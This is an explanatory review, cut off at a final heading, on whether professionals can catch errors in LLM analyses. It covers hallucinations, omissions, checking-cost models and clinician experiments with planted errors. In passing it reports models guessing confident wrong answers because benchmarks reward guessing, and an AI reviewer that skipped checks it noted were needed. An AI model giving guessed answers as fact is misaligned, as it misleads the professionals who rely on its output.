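# Can professionals verify LLM analyses? Checking effort, missed errors and over-reliance

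## What it means to check an LLM's analysis

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that generates text using patterns learned from a very large collection of documents. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Doctors, lawyers and psychologists use them to summarize a patient's record, suggest a diagnosis or draft a legal memo. An LLM analysis is an interpretation, summary or recommendation that a model writes from material a professional is responsible for. An expert-facing tool is software that gives its output to a trained professional, who decides what to do with it.

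Courts and professional bodies count on the person checking an LLM's analysis to catch its mistakes. In 2026, for instance, New York's court system adopted a policy with a model rule, which judges may apply, requiring anyone who files a document prepared with AI to "carefully review" it. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, read the state's court rules, ethics opinions and bar reports on AI and found that they treat careful human review as sufficient protection. Williams adds that existing studies of legal AI measure how often the tools fail, but not how likely people are to notice.

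Verifying an LLM's analysis means finding out whether a particular output is correct by comparing it with something else, such as the session notes, the cited case or a blood test. Rereading a summary and finding it coherent doesn't verify it, because text from an LLM is nearly always coherent.

### Why wrong text reads as well as right text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces LLM errors to both stages of training. During pretraining, the model fits the distribution of language in its training text. It learns spelling and phrasing well because their patterns recur constantly, but there is no pattern from which it could learn a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. This follows from a more general result that a model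 generates errors at no less than roughly twice the rate at which the same model, used as a classifier, misclassifies statements as valid or invalid.

Developers then refine the model, partly to reduce such errors. But most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing always has the better expected score. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for one author's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can also make mistakes when the information it needs is in the prompt. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials.

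*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that LLMs present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as everything else. Readers can easily mistake that fluency for reliability.

### A patient's month on half a page

Suppose a psychologist opens a half-page summary of a patient's past month, which an LLM wrote from nightly sleep figures from a wristband, weekly scores on a depression questionnaire, and the notes of four sessions. Most of it is right. It reports that in the third week the patient's average sleep fell from seven hours to under six and his questionnaire score rose from 11 to 16, and both changes are in the record. But the summary has three faults.

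The summary mentions a panic attack at work that the patient supposedly described in the third session, but no session note contains one. This is a hallucination, a statement that is false or has no basis in the source material. The summary also leaves out the patient's remark, recorded in the notes of the second session, that his family would be better off without him. This is an omission, meaning that something important in the source material is missing from the output. The last line attributes the patient's worsening mood to poor sleep. The figures are correct, but low mood also disturbs sleep, and according to the notes the patient separated from his wife that same week. This is an unsupported inference, a conclusion that goes further than the facts cited for it, even where those facts are correct.

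The psychologist can catch the error about the panic attack by reading the notes of the third session, and then the other three in case the model only got the date wrong. That takes a few minutes, and she knows when she is done. To find the missing remark, she has to read all the notes without knowing what she is looking for, because nothing on the half page points to it and, with thirty other patients, she can't count on remembering it. Williams makes the same distinction in legal work, where a lawyer can check a misquoted case against the record but can find a missing authority only by redoing the research.

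Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, give an idea of the difference in labour. They had doctors review 450 LLM-written notes of primary care consultations in both directions. Looking for hallucinations meant comparing 12,999 sentences of notes with the transcripts. Looking for omissions meant going through 49,590 sentences of transcript, nearly four times as many. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47% of the note sentences and judged that the notes had wrongly left out 3.45% of the transcript sentences. They classed 84 of the hallucinations and 286 of the omissions as major, meaning that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. So the kind of error that takes more work to find was also the more common one, even among the serious cases. (The rates pool 18 versions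 of the prompt and workflow, some much worse than others.)

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing what the study counted. Asgari and colleagues include false causal links, which made up 20 of their 191 cases. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) counts any misleading medical content as hallucination, including flawed chains of reasoning. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026), a review of 21 sources, concludes that the lack of a common definition makes findings hard to compare.

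### Checking the source, the reading and the conclusion

*Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a newsletter article for physicians, divides checking an AI answer into three steps. The reader first checks whether the source exists and contains what the model attributes to it, then whether the model interpreted it correctly, and finally whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the particular patient. Research on medical, legal and scientific text supports this division and gives some idea of how the difficulty grows from one step to the next.

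Software can largely take over the checking of sources. A database lookup exposes most invented court cases, and a simple program can compare a quotation with the original letter by letter. The psychologist's panic attack fails this check. But a genuine quote may not fully support the claim it is attached to. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) tested fourteen models on 222 synthetic clinical questions, with instructions to back every claim with a word-for-word quote from heart and diabetes guidelines. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quote for 98.0% of its claims, but a second LLM judged that the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 78.3%. Most of the shortfall came from quotes that covered only some details of a claim. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline passages for better quotes, the figure for Claude Opus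 5 rose to 85.1%. Most of its claims were therefore sound, but a doctor could not have confirmed many of them from the quotes it gave.

Checking an LLM's reading of a source means opening the source and understanding it. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial legal research tools, separates correctness (whether the answer is true) from groundedness (whether the cited source supports it), and calls an answer "misgrounded" when the citation is real but does not support the claim. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI produced a real case. A reader who only checked that the case existed would have missed the error. Similarly, the psychologist's summary might present the average sleep figure in the file as the average for the month, when the wristband recorded only twelve nights.

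Models also have trouble checking at this level. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real legal citations and asked fourteen model configurations whether each still supported its claim. They caught 93–100% of the citations to a wrong case. When only the page number within the right case was wrong, they caught 37–61% in court opinions and 52–83% in legal briefs, often accepting a page because it dealt with the same topic. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that misrepresented content was the hardest error to detect for every system it tested. These results come from software, so they don't directly show whether lawyers would do better or worse.

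A reader can't check the claim about sleep and mood by opening a page. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) explains why this level of checking takes so much work, using scientific papers as the case. A scientist holds a network of claims, evidence and assumptions in mind and flattens it into prose. To check the argument, a reader has to rebuild the network by finding the central claims, locating the evidence for each, recovering the unstated assumptions and judging whether the support holds. Every new reader has to repeat this work. Ma adds that when an AI system wrote the text, there may never have been such a network.

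The psychologist would have to ask what else changed in the third week, whether the patient's mood dropped before his sleep did, and how he reacted to earlier bad spells. By the time she can answer, she has written her own account of the month, which is the work the summary was supposed to save her. Refuting a conclusion can take much less work than confirming it. If the questionnaire score had risen a week before his sleep declined, the dates alone would have refuted the claim. Catching omissions also requires this level of checking, since only someone who knows the whole record can see that the remark about his family changes the conclusion the summary should contain.

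### Why 90% right can mean nothing caught

To score a reviewer, researchers need a ground truth, an independent standard by which an output counts as right or wrong. The session notes provide one for the panic attack. The only standard for the cause of the patient's low mood may be the opinion of other psychologists, who could disagree. Many experiments therefore use planted errors, which the researchers insert themselves so that they know exactly what there is to find.

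The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs (or wrong statements) that a reviewer identifies as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects as wrong. An error still in the work after the review is an escaped error. Take 100 summaries of which the model got 90 right, and three invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | Wrong summaries caught, of 10 | Correct summaries rejected, of 90 | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Right decisions |
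|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Checks, and is quick to reject | 6 | 9 | 60% | 10% | 87% |
| Checks, and rejects less readily | 6 | 3 | 60% | 3.3% | 93% |

Overall accuracy mostly reflects how often the model is right. If ten of 100 summaries contain errors, a reviewer who accepts them all makes the right decision 90% of the time but detects no errors. A colleague who catches six of the errors but also rejects nine good summaries scores lower, at 87%, despite missing only four errors. If the model were right half the time, the first reviewer's score would drop to 50% with no change in behaviour. Scoring each sentence separately makes accuracy look even better. Someone checking only for hallucinations who approved every sentence of the notes that Asgari and colleagues collected would have been right on about 98.5% of the sentences.

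The detection rate and the false alarm rate have to be read together, because a reviewer who rejects everything detects every error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a signal detection problem, a framework from psychology that separates how well people tell good from bad and how readily they say "bad". A common measure of the first is d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve. In Verma's study, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong-page citations in court opinions, the most of any model, but it also flagged 34.9% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 36.5% of the wrong-page citations and flagged 4.1% of the valid ones. Their d′ is about 0.7 for GPT-4o and 1.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, so Claude Opus 4.6 was much better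 at telling the citations apart, even though it caught the fewest errors.

Researchers call accepting wrong output over-reliance and rejecting correct output under-reliance. Both terms describe what people do, not how much they trust the tool. A lawyer may distrust a program and still file what it wrote to meet a deadline. People seldom accept or reject a long text as a whole, so *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) counts failing to spot errors in flawed output as over-reliance and needlessly correcting sound output as under-reliance.

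Appropriate reliance requires telling correct output from incorrect output and accepting only the correct output. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that people who accept every suggestion from an accurate system perform well, but are complying rather than relying on it appropriately. They found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, but 20 of these used novices, so there is little evidence about professionals.

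### Can they, do they try, and do they know?

A low detection rate can have different causes. The psychologist may have checked the claim about sleep against the notes and misjudged it, or she may never have opened them. A link to the notes might help in the second case but would not help in the first. Experiments that tell people to look for planted errors measure whether they can find them, but not whether they would look without being told. To learn that, researchers have to study ordinary work, for instance through logs of who opened the source documents. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people may rely on the output without checking it properly when a task demands more time and attention than they have.

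Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite available evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring decisions, quotes an older definition that describes people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias covers two kinds of mistake, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* applies both to clinical practice. A psychologist makes a commission error if she plans treatment for panic attacks because they appear in an AI summary, although her own notes contain none. She makes an omission error if she fails to ask about suicidal thoughts because the summary did not prompt her to. An omission error is therefore different from an omission, which is a gap in the text.

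Studies often measure effort with the NASA-TLX, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. After the task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, they also compare these six scales in pairs, and the comparisons determine each scale's weight in the total score. A low score after a review may mean that checking was easy or that the reviewer hardly checked, so researchers also need the detection rate to tell which.

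Calibration is how closely a person's or model's confidence matches how often they are right. If the psychologist is well calibrated and marks twenty statements as "90% sure", about eighteen should be correct. Williams applies the word to a lawyer's confidence in a tool, which has to match what the tool can do on that particular task. A psychologist may be well calibrated about the software but not about herself if she has a fair idea of how often it errs but overrates her ability to catch the errors.

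An LLM usually gives reasons for its answer, and how well a reader can check the answer depends partly on those reasons. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) introduces the term error verifiability for how well such reasons let a reader tell right answers from wrong ones. If the reasons for wrong answers are as convincing as the reasons for right ones, a careful reader may be equally sure of both.

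## Models of what checking costs and when it pays

Several researchers theorize that people check an AI's output only as much as seems worth the effort. A psychologist who accepts a summary without opening the session notes, for example, may have judged, consciously or not, that reading them wasn't worth the time. If the researchers are right, errors get through partly because checking takes a long time or because the reviewer loses little by missing one, and an employer or a software designer can change both.

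### Mazes and fifty-cent bonuses

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe over-reliance as a choice to accept an AI's answer rather than verify it or solve the task alone. They tested this in five studies with 731 online crowd workers, who had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone (83.5% in pilot studies). Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

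Drawing the route reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, but made no detectable difference in small and medium ones. Other participants got the route as written directions ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. They accepted wrong answers about as often as people who got no explanation. When the drawn route turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Participants also over-relied less when a correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent.

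Both the effort of checking and the reward for being right changed how often people accepted wrong answers in the maze task. But a maze has one correct exit, and every wrong route contained a visible mistake, whereas an LLM can give plausible reasons for a wrong diagnosis. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to professionals or to high-stakes decisions.

People who use LLMs describe a similar trade-off. In the qualitative study *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 51% of participants said they check output selectively, 38% always and 11% never. One participant reported checking more when a wrong answer would do more harm and when he didn't know enough to judge the answer himself.

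### Explanations help if they make checking cheaper

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it helps a person verify the AI's answer, and that it need not describe how the AI reached that answer. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. If it says that a film review is positive and highlights the words "the special effects wowed me", the reader still has to read the rest, because the review may end by calling the film terrible.

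Fok and Weld compiled results for 29 tasks from published experiments and asked whether a person and an AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five tasks where the explanation let the person verify the AI's answer. It did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three tasks people did as well without the explanation. Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, after the results had been published, so the comparison illustrates their theory more than it tests it.

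Even a very inaccurate AI can help if its answers are easy enough to check. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels only 10% of images correctly and a person who labels 80% correctly. If the person can tell at once when the AI is right, and otherwise does the work alone, their joint accuracy is 82%.

An explanation can also make only part of the answer easy to check. Fok and Weld expect that drawing the path to one exit of a maze would not help someone who has to find the nearest of three exits, because they need all three paths to compare. The psychologist has the same problem when she checks the claim that poor sleep lowered her patient's mood, because the sleep figures cover only one possible cause.

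### How many minutes to check

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a reviewer should check. Suppose that an LLM's draft contains an error with probability q and that the reviewer checks it for V minutes. If there is an error, finding it takes k minutes on average, and each further minute of checking is as likely to expose it as the one before. The chance of having found it after V minutes is then

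1 − exp(−V/k)

With k = 5, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error within five minutes and an 86% chance within ten. The second five minutes add less because the reviewer may already have found it.

An error the reviewer finds costs R minutes to repair. An error that escapes costs c minutes later on, often to somebody else. The expected cost of checking for V minutes, including repairs and escaped errors, is

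V + q × [(1 − exp(−V/k)) × R + exp(−V/k) × c]

Another minute of checking costs one minute. In return, it may expose an error that is still there, which saves c − R minutes. The expected saving from that extra minute is

(q/k) × exp(−V/k) × (c − R)

Before any checking, when V is zero, this comes to q(c − R)/k. If that is less than one minute, even the first minute of checking costs more than it saves. Checking therefore pays only if the error rate is above

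q* = k/(c − R)

Above this threshold, the reviewer should continue until another minute saves exactly one minute. Setting the expected saving equal to 1 and solving for V gives the best checking time:

V* = k ln(q/q*)

Lijo takes the mathematics from search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy.

With k = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, an escaped error wastes ten hours, and the threshold q* is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, the best checking time is 5 × ln(0.10/0.0085), or a little over 12 minutes. A reviewer who uses the same formula but believes the error rate is only 1% will stop after 50 seconds. The table shows the average time per draft that results from each reviewer's choice when the true rate is 10%.

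| | Believes 10% (correct) | Believes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent checking | 12.3 | 0.8 |
| Minutes spent repairing errors | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Minutes lost later to escaped errors | 5.1 | 50.8 |
| Total minutes | 18.3 | 51.8 |
| Escaped errors per 100 drafts | 0.85 | 8.5 |

Compared with the calibrated reviewer, the over-trusting reviewer misses ten times as many errors and loses about 33.5 minutes per draft. But timing only their work at the desk would show the over-trusting reviewer finishing 12 minutes sooner.

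More generally, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses k(m − 1 − ln m) minutes, provided that both reviewers check at least a little. The formula also covers overestimates, where m is below 1, and these lose less time than underestimates by the same factor. In the example, where the true error rate is 10%, a reviewer who believes it is 2% loses about 12 minutes per draft, while one who believes it is 50% loses only about four. Lijo concludes that if a reviewer has to be wrong about the tool, it is better to trust it too little.

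### Why a better LLM may not mean fewer errors

At the best stopping point, the chance that a draft still contains an error is q × exp(−V*/k), which equals q*. The LLM's own error rate has dropped out. As long as that rate is above the threshold, a calibrated reviewer lets through the same number of errors per 100 drafts however good the LLM is. With the same costs as before:

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time | Errors caught | Escaped errors per 100 drafts |
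|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 0.5 |

As the LLM improves, the reviewer checks less, so the work takes less time but contains no fewer errors. This holds while the LLM's error rate is above q*, and each tenfold reduction in that range saves 11.5 minutes. Below q*, the reviewer stops checking and all the LLM's errors remain in the finished work, so further improvement reduces errors.

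The third column helps in interpreting experiments. When only one draft in a hundred is wrong, the best policy in the example catches just 15% of errors. If researchers then plant errors in a third of the drafts without telling reviewers, the same policy does much more harm. A low detection rate in such a study may therefore reflect what participants expected of the tool rather than carelessness.

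It also complicates the usual definition of over-reliance. Fok and Weld call that definition outcome-graded and object that nobody can apply it until the right answer is known. They prefer to ask whether the person relied on the human or the AI, whichever was more likely to be right, and call this strategy-graded reliance. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, following the AI is sensible even when it turns out to be wrong. By the usual definition, Lijo's calibrated reviewer still over-relies on a few drafts.

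An employer can let fewer errors through by making them quicker to find. If better links to the source notes cut k from 5 minutes to 2.5, q* falls to about 0.42%. If the LLM errs in 10% of drafts, the reviewer then checks for eight minutes instead of twelve and lets through half as many errors. If it errs in only 1%, the reviewer checks for about two minutes instead of one, because a minute of checking now finds more. These figures illustrate Fok and Weld's argument.

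*The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, similarly argues that a tool's value depends on how much work it takes to check an output compared with producing it. Copying fields out of documents is slow but quick to check, so a tool that does it can be worth using even if someone reviews everything. A tool isn't worth using where judging its output takes nearly as much work as making the decision.

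### The break-even cost of an error

A manager can work out whether a tool saves time overall without a theory of how people check. Lijo proposes comparing finished work done with and without the tool, using a blind audit to count the errors left in each. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task gives the break-even time for fixing an error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, the break-even time is 18/0.03 = 600 minutes, so the tool saves time overall if each extra error takes less than ten hours to fix.

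In the worked example, the over-trusting reviewer saves about 12 minutes per draft compared with the calibrated one, but lets through 7.6 more errors per hundred drafts. This saves time overall only if each escaped error leads to a loss of less than about 160 minutes. The example puts that loss at 600 minutes, so the over-trusting reviewer loses more time than they save.

Lijo applies the measure to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were right 70.6% of the time, and a group that also received an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and was right 60.0% of the time. For both groups, GPT-4 saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to catch and undo, which is longer than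 the whole task took. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept this trade-off.

The consultants may have checked little because they trusted GPT-4 too much, or because they knew it could be wrong but a mistake in an experiment had no consequences for them. As Lijo points out, we can't distinguish between these explanations from the published data.

### Where the assumptions fail

The model allows one important error per draft. The summary of the patient's month had three, and some take much longer to find than others. If finding an omission takes 30 minutes on average instead of five, q* rises from 0.85% to 5.1%, so omissions have to be six times as common before looking for them is worthwhile. A reviewer who follows the formula will catch invented panic attacks but miss remarks that the summary left out, unless the omissions are much more harmful.

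The exponential curve assumes that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find any error. But a psychologist who doubts that poor sleep caused the low mood may never find out, however long she reads. A reviewer who compares every line of a short document with the source, on the other hand, will find a wrong figure and can then stop. When Lijo tried other detection curves, the logarithmic rule for checking time failed and the number of escaped errors per 100 drafts was no longer constant. Over-trust still never made the work slower or more accurate, and in 11 of 12 comparisons it made the work both faster and less accurate. Even with the exponential curve, the number of escaped errors stays constant only if the reviewer sticks to a planned checking time. If the reviewer stops at the first error, slightly more errors escape as the LLM gets better, rising from 0.60% of drafts when the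 error rate is 30% to 0.84% when it is 2%.

Lijo's reviewer never rejects a correct statement. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) uses a detection formula that fixes the false alarm rate in advance. The chance of detecting an error is

1 − Φ(a − b√I)

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, b is the size of the error and I is the amount of evidence. A stricter limit on false alarms raises a, which lowers detection. The reviewer's skill, the number of inspection steps and any automated checker all add to I. Software can therefore make up for weak human skill, but only while it is working. Lijo reckons that false alarms would add repair time and change the exact formulas, but over-trust would still make the work faster and worse.

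The hardest assumption to meet is that the reviewer knows q. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) instead assumes that users may see overall benchmark scores but not how reliable the AI is on the task in front of them. An LLM can be right on 99% of routine notes and wrong on half of the unusual ones, so its average accuracy is a poor guide for a psychologist checking the note on today's patient. Measuring the error rate takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, someone would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

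The reviewer also has to know c, but nobody can say how many minutes of lost time a missed sign of suicide risk is equivalent to. If an escaped error is equivalent to losing one hour, q* is 10%, and checking isn't worthwhile in the worked example. If it is equivalent to losing a thousand hours, the reviewer should check for 35 minutes, by which time the psychologist could probably have read all four sets of notes.

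### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two of the predictions in an experiment that used AI models instead of people as reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs that gave three financial figures for each of three companies. Some briefs contained one planted wrong figure. The model could look up lines in the companies' filings, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure. Lijo told it to count each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. A full check therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

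When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose. The formula predicts a gradual increase, but in 96% of 120 reviews the reviewer looked up either none of the nine lines or all of them. At an error rate of 2%, three in four reviews involved no lookups. At 5%, just over half were full checks, and from 10% upwards all were.

In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs were wrong, but Lijo told the reviewer, Sonnet, that the rate was 3%. Sonnet then looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the briefs. When Lijo gave it the true rate, no wrong figures survived. Under the time values Lijo had set, understating the rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but led to errors equivalent to 135 minutes per brief. Sonnet corrected the figure all 20 times that it opened a line that exposed an error. A warning to treat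 the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, Sonnet wrote that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

This is good evidence that a wrong belief about the error rate can let errors escape purely by reducing checking effort, but weak evidence about professionals, who aren't given a list of penalties for their mistakes. Lijo acknowledges that a model that does the arithmetic in its instructions is following instructions. Because nine lookups found every planted error, the experiment couldn't test the claim that better LLMs leave the number of escaped errors per 100 drafts unchanged.

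Other AI models check more than is worthwhile. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), models could pay to test a collaborator before relying on it. In 32 scenarios the best choice was not to test, but Gemini paid for a test in 26 of them and Sonnet in 29. Across six models, 107 of the 108 unnecessary tests were of the collaborator that was certain to stay. An unnecessary test could add little to the expected total cost, which rose from 10.009 to 10.262 in one scenario.

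### When somebody else pays for the error

The reviewer in Lijo's model counts the full loss from a missed error, even if a client or patient bears it. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), the worker and the employer have different stakes. The worker decides whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI, and how hard to verify the result, by weighing the personal benefit of success against the effort. The employer usually gains more from success and loses more from failure than the worker does, but bears only part of the burden of that effort.

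In their model, as in Lijo's, each extra bit of checking finds less than the one before, but the worker's behaviour changes abruptly. The worker's expected payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing. The worker does the task by hand, delegates and verifies, or delegates without verifying, and a slight change in ability can make the worker switch from one to another.

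A better AI can then make the results worse. In one of their illustrations, the worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and the AI gets 65% right. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer. The worker is bad at spotting errors, and doing a task by hand takes effort equivalent to one unit. Working by hand brings the worker 3.5 units on average after subtracting effort, and delegating without checking brings 3.1, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating without checking brings 3.8. The worker then delegates, and the share of tasks done correctly falls from 75% to 70%. If the worker mistakenly believes that the AI has improved to 70%, the worker also delegates, and the share falls to 65%.

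Lijo's main equations rule this out because Lijo assumes in them that the worker always uses the LLM. The danger Huang and colleagues describe is that people stop doing work they did better themselves, which can happen even if they judge the AI correctly and act sensibly in their own interest.

Huang and colleagues have not shown that professionals behave this way. To show how the model could use real data, they applied it to one clinician's results on 38 cases from a study of AI-assisted diagnosis. The clinician got all 14 findings right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when using the AI, compared with 36.8% for the AI alone. From this they estimate that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, an estimate they describe as an illustration. It means very little, because the gap between 36.8% and 39.5% is one case out of 38.

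The model suggests that an employer could influence whether workers check results by changing time limits and pay. A tight time limit can rule out both careful verification and working by hand, which leaves unchecked delegation. Paying workers a larger share of the benefit from correct results helps in some cases and backfires in others, partly because the employer gives up some of its own gain. A direct reward for verifying makes unchecked delegation less attractive, but it requires some record of the checking, such as a log of the source documents the worker opened.

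## Experiments in which doctors were shown wrong LLM output

Experiments with planted errors usually compare the decisions of doctors who see wrong LLM output with those of doctors who see correct output. In most of these experiments, wrong output changes doctors' decisions. The size of the effect varies widely with the doctors' experience and the task, and some doctors were almost unaffected by the errors.

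### Three wrong recommendations out of six

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional medical resources. Half got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

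The main outcome was a score for diagnostic reasoning. Three physicians graded each answer without knowing which group it came from, judging whether it listed plausible diagnoses, gave suitable evidence for and against them, and proposed sensible next steps. Participants shown error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those shown flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

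The physicians' top diagnosis in the trial was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. Ashoo, who cites the version *NEJM AI* published in April 2026, gives accuracies of 90% and 76%, which match the top-diagnosis figures, not the reasoning scores.

Both averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in top diagnoses implies a gap of about 29 points on the flawed cases. The treatment group would then have picked the right diagnosis in roughly 62% of them. But 30% of that group never looked at the recommendations. If they did as well as the control group, the physicians who did look got only about half of the flawed cases right. This rough estimate suggests that the physicians neither followed GPT-4o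 blindly nor reliably caught its errors.

The trial had no group working without an LLM. The control group got correct advice on the same three cases, so part of the gap may be because correct advice helped that group, rather than because errors harmed the other. The scoring may also have widened the gap in reasoning scores. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025), describes a rubric designed specifically to detect uncritical acceptance of wrong information. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI, including this trial, doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

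All the physicians in the trial had 20 hours of AI training, which was not enough to prevent automation bias. Ashoo writes that the training made no difference to the bias, but the trial can't show that without an untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have done worse.

Other evidence on training is indirect. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 372 senior medical students who used AI tools under supervision during a year of clinical rotations. Students who engaged more with the tools later reported higher AI literacy, which predicted higher scores for critical thinking. But the students rated themselves, and a student who feels better at judging AI output may not catch more errors. The tools also included image-reading software and decision support in health records,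 so the survey wasn't specifically about LLMs.

### Five out of six hallucinations missed

Ashoo also describes a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested whether junior clinicians could identify hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o. In simulated encounters, they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations. Because 87% of the clinicians found at least one, a few inattentive participants don't explain the low average.

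Ashoo gives no false alarm rate, so the clinicians may have rarely objected to anything, or objected often but to the wrong statements.

Clinicians were no better at detecting errors when the clinical stakes were higher. This may count against the idea that people check more when a missed error would do more harm. But the cases were simulated, so no patient could be harmed, and the clinicians may have had equally little incentive to check all of them. They may also have tried harder in the serious cases but not known enough to recognize the errors.

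Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, reports on a smaller experiment that does give both rates. Twenty physicians in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each read four research abstracts that GPT-5 had written in its Thinking mode. Two made accurate claims, and two made false claims with plausible explanations. The physicians said whether they would act on each abstract:

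| | Would act on it | Would not act on it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 readings of accurate abstracts | 31 | 9 |
| 40 readings of false abstracts | 23 | 17 |

If a refusal to act counts as rejecting the abstract, doctors rejected false abstracts 43% of the time (the detection rate) and accurate ones 23% of the time (the false alarm rate). The corresponding d′ is about 0.57, where zero would mean that they couldn't tell accurate abstracts from false ones. This estimate is uncertain because there were so few readings. The odds of acting were 2.55 times as high for accurate abstracts as for false ones, but the 95% confidence interval, 0.96 to 6.73, includes 1, which would mean no difference.

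The physicians rated accurate and false abstracts similarly for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar. They gave higher ratings for accuracy, precision and structure to the abstracts they would act on. Yesil concludes that persuasiveness determined what they would do. The ratings don't prove this, because a physician who believes an abstract for any other reason will also rate it as accurate. A doctor may also believe a finding but want more evidence before changing a treatment, so refusing to act doesn't necessarily mean detecting a falsehood. The experiment does show that reading a well-written abstract did little to help these doctors decide whether it was true.

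### Medical students who could only guess

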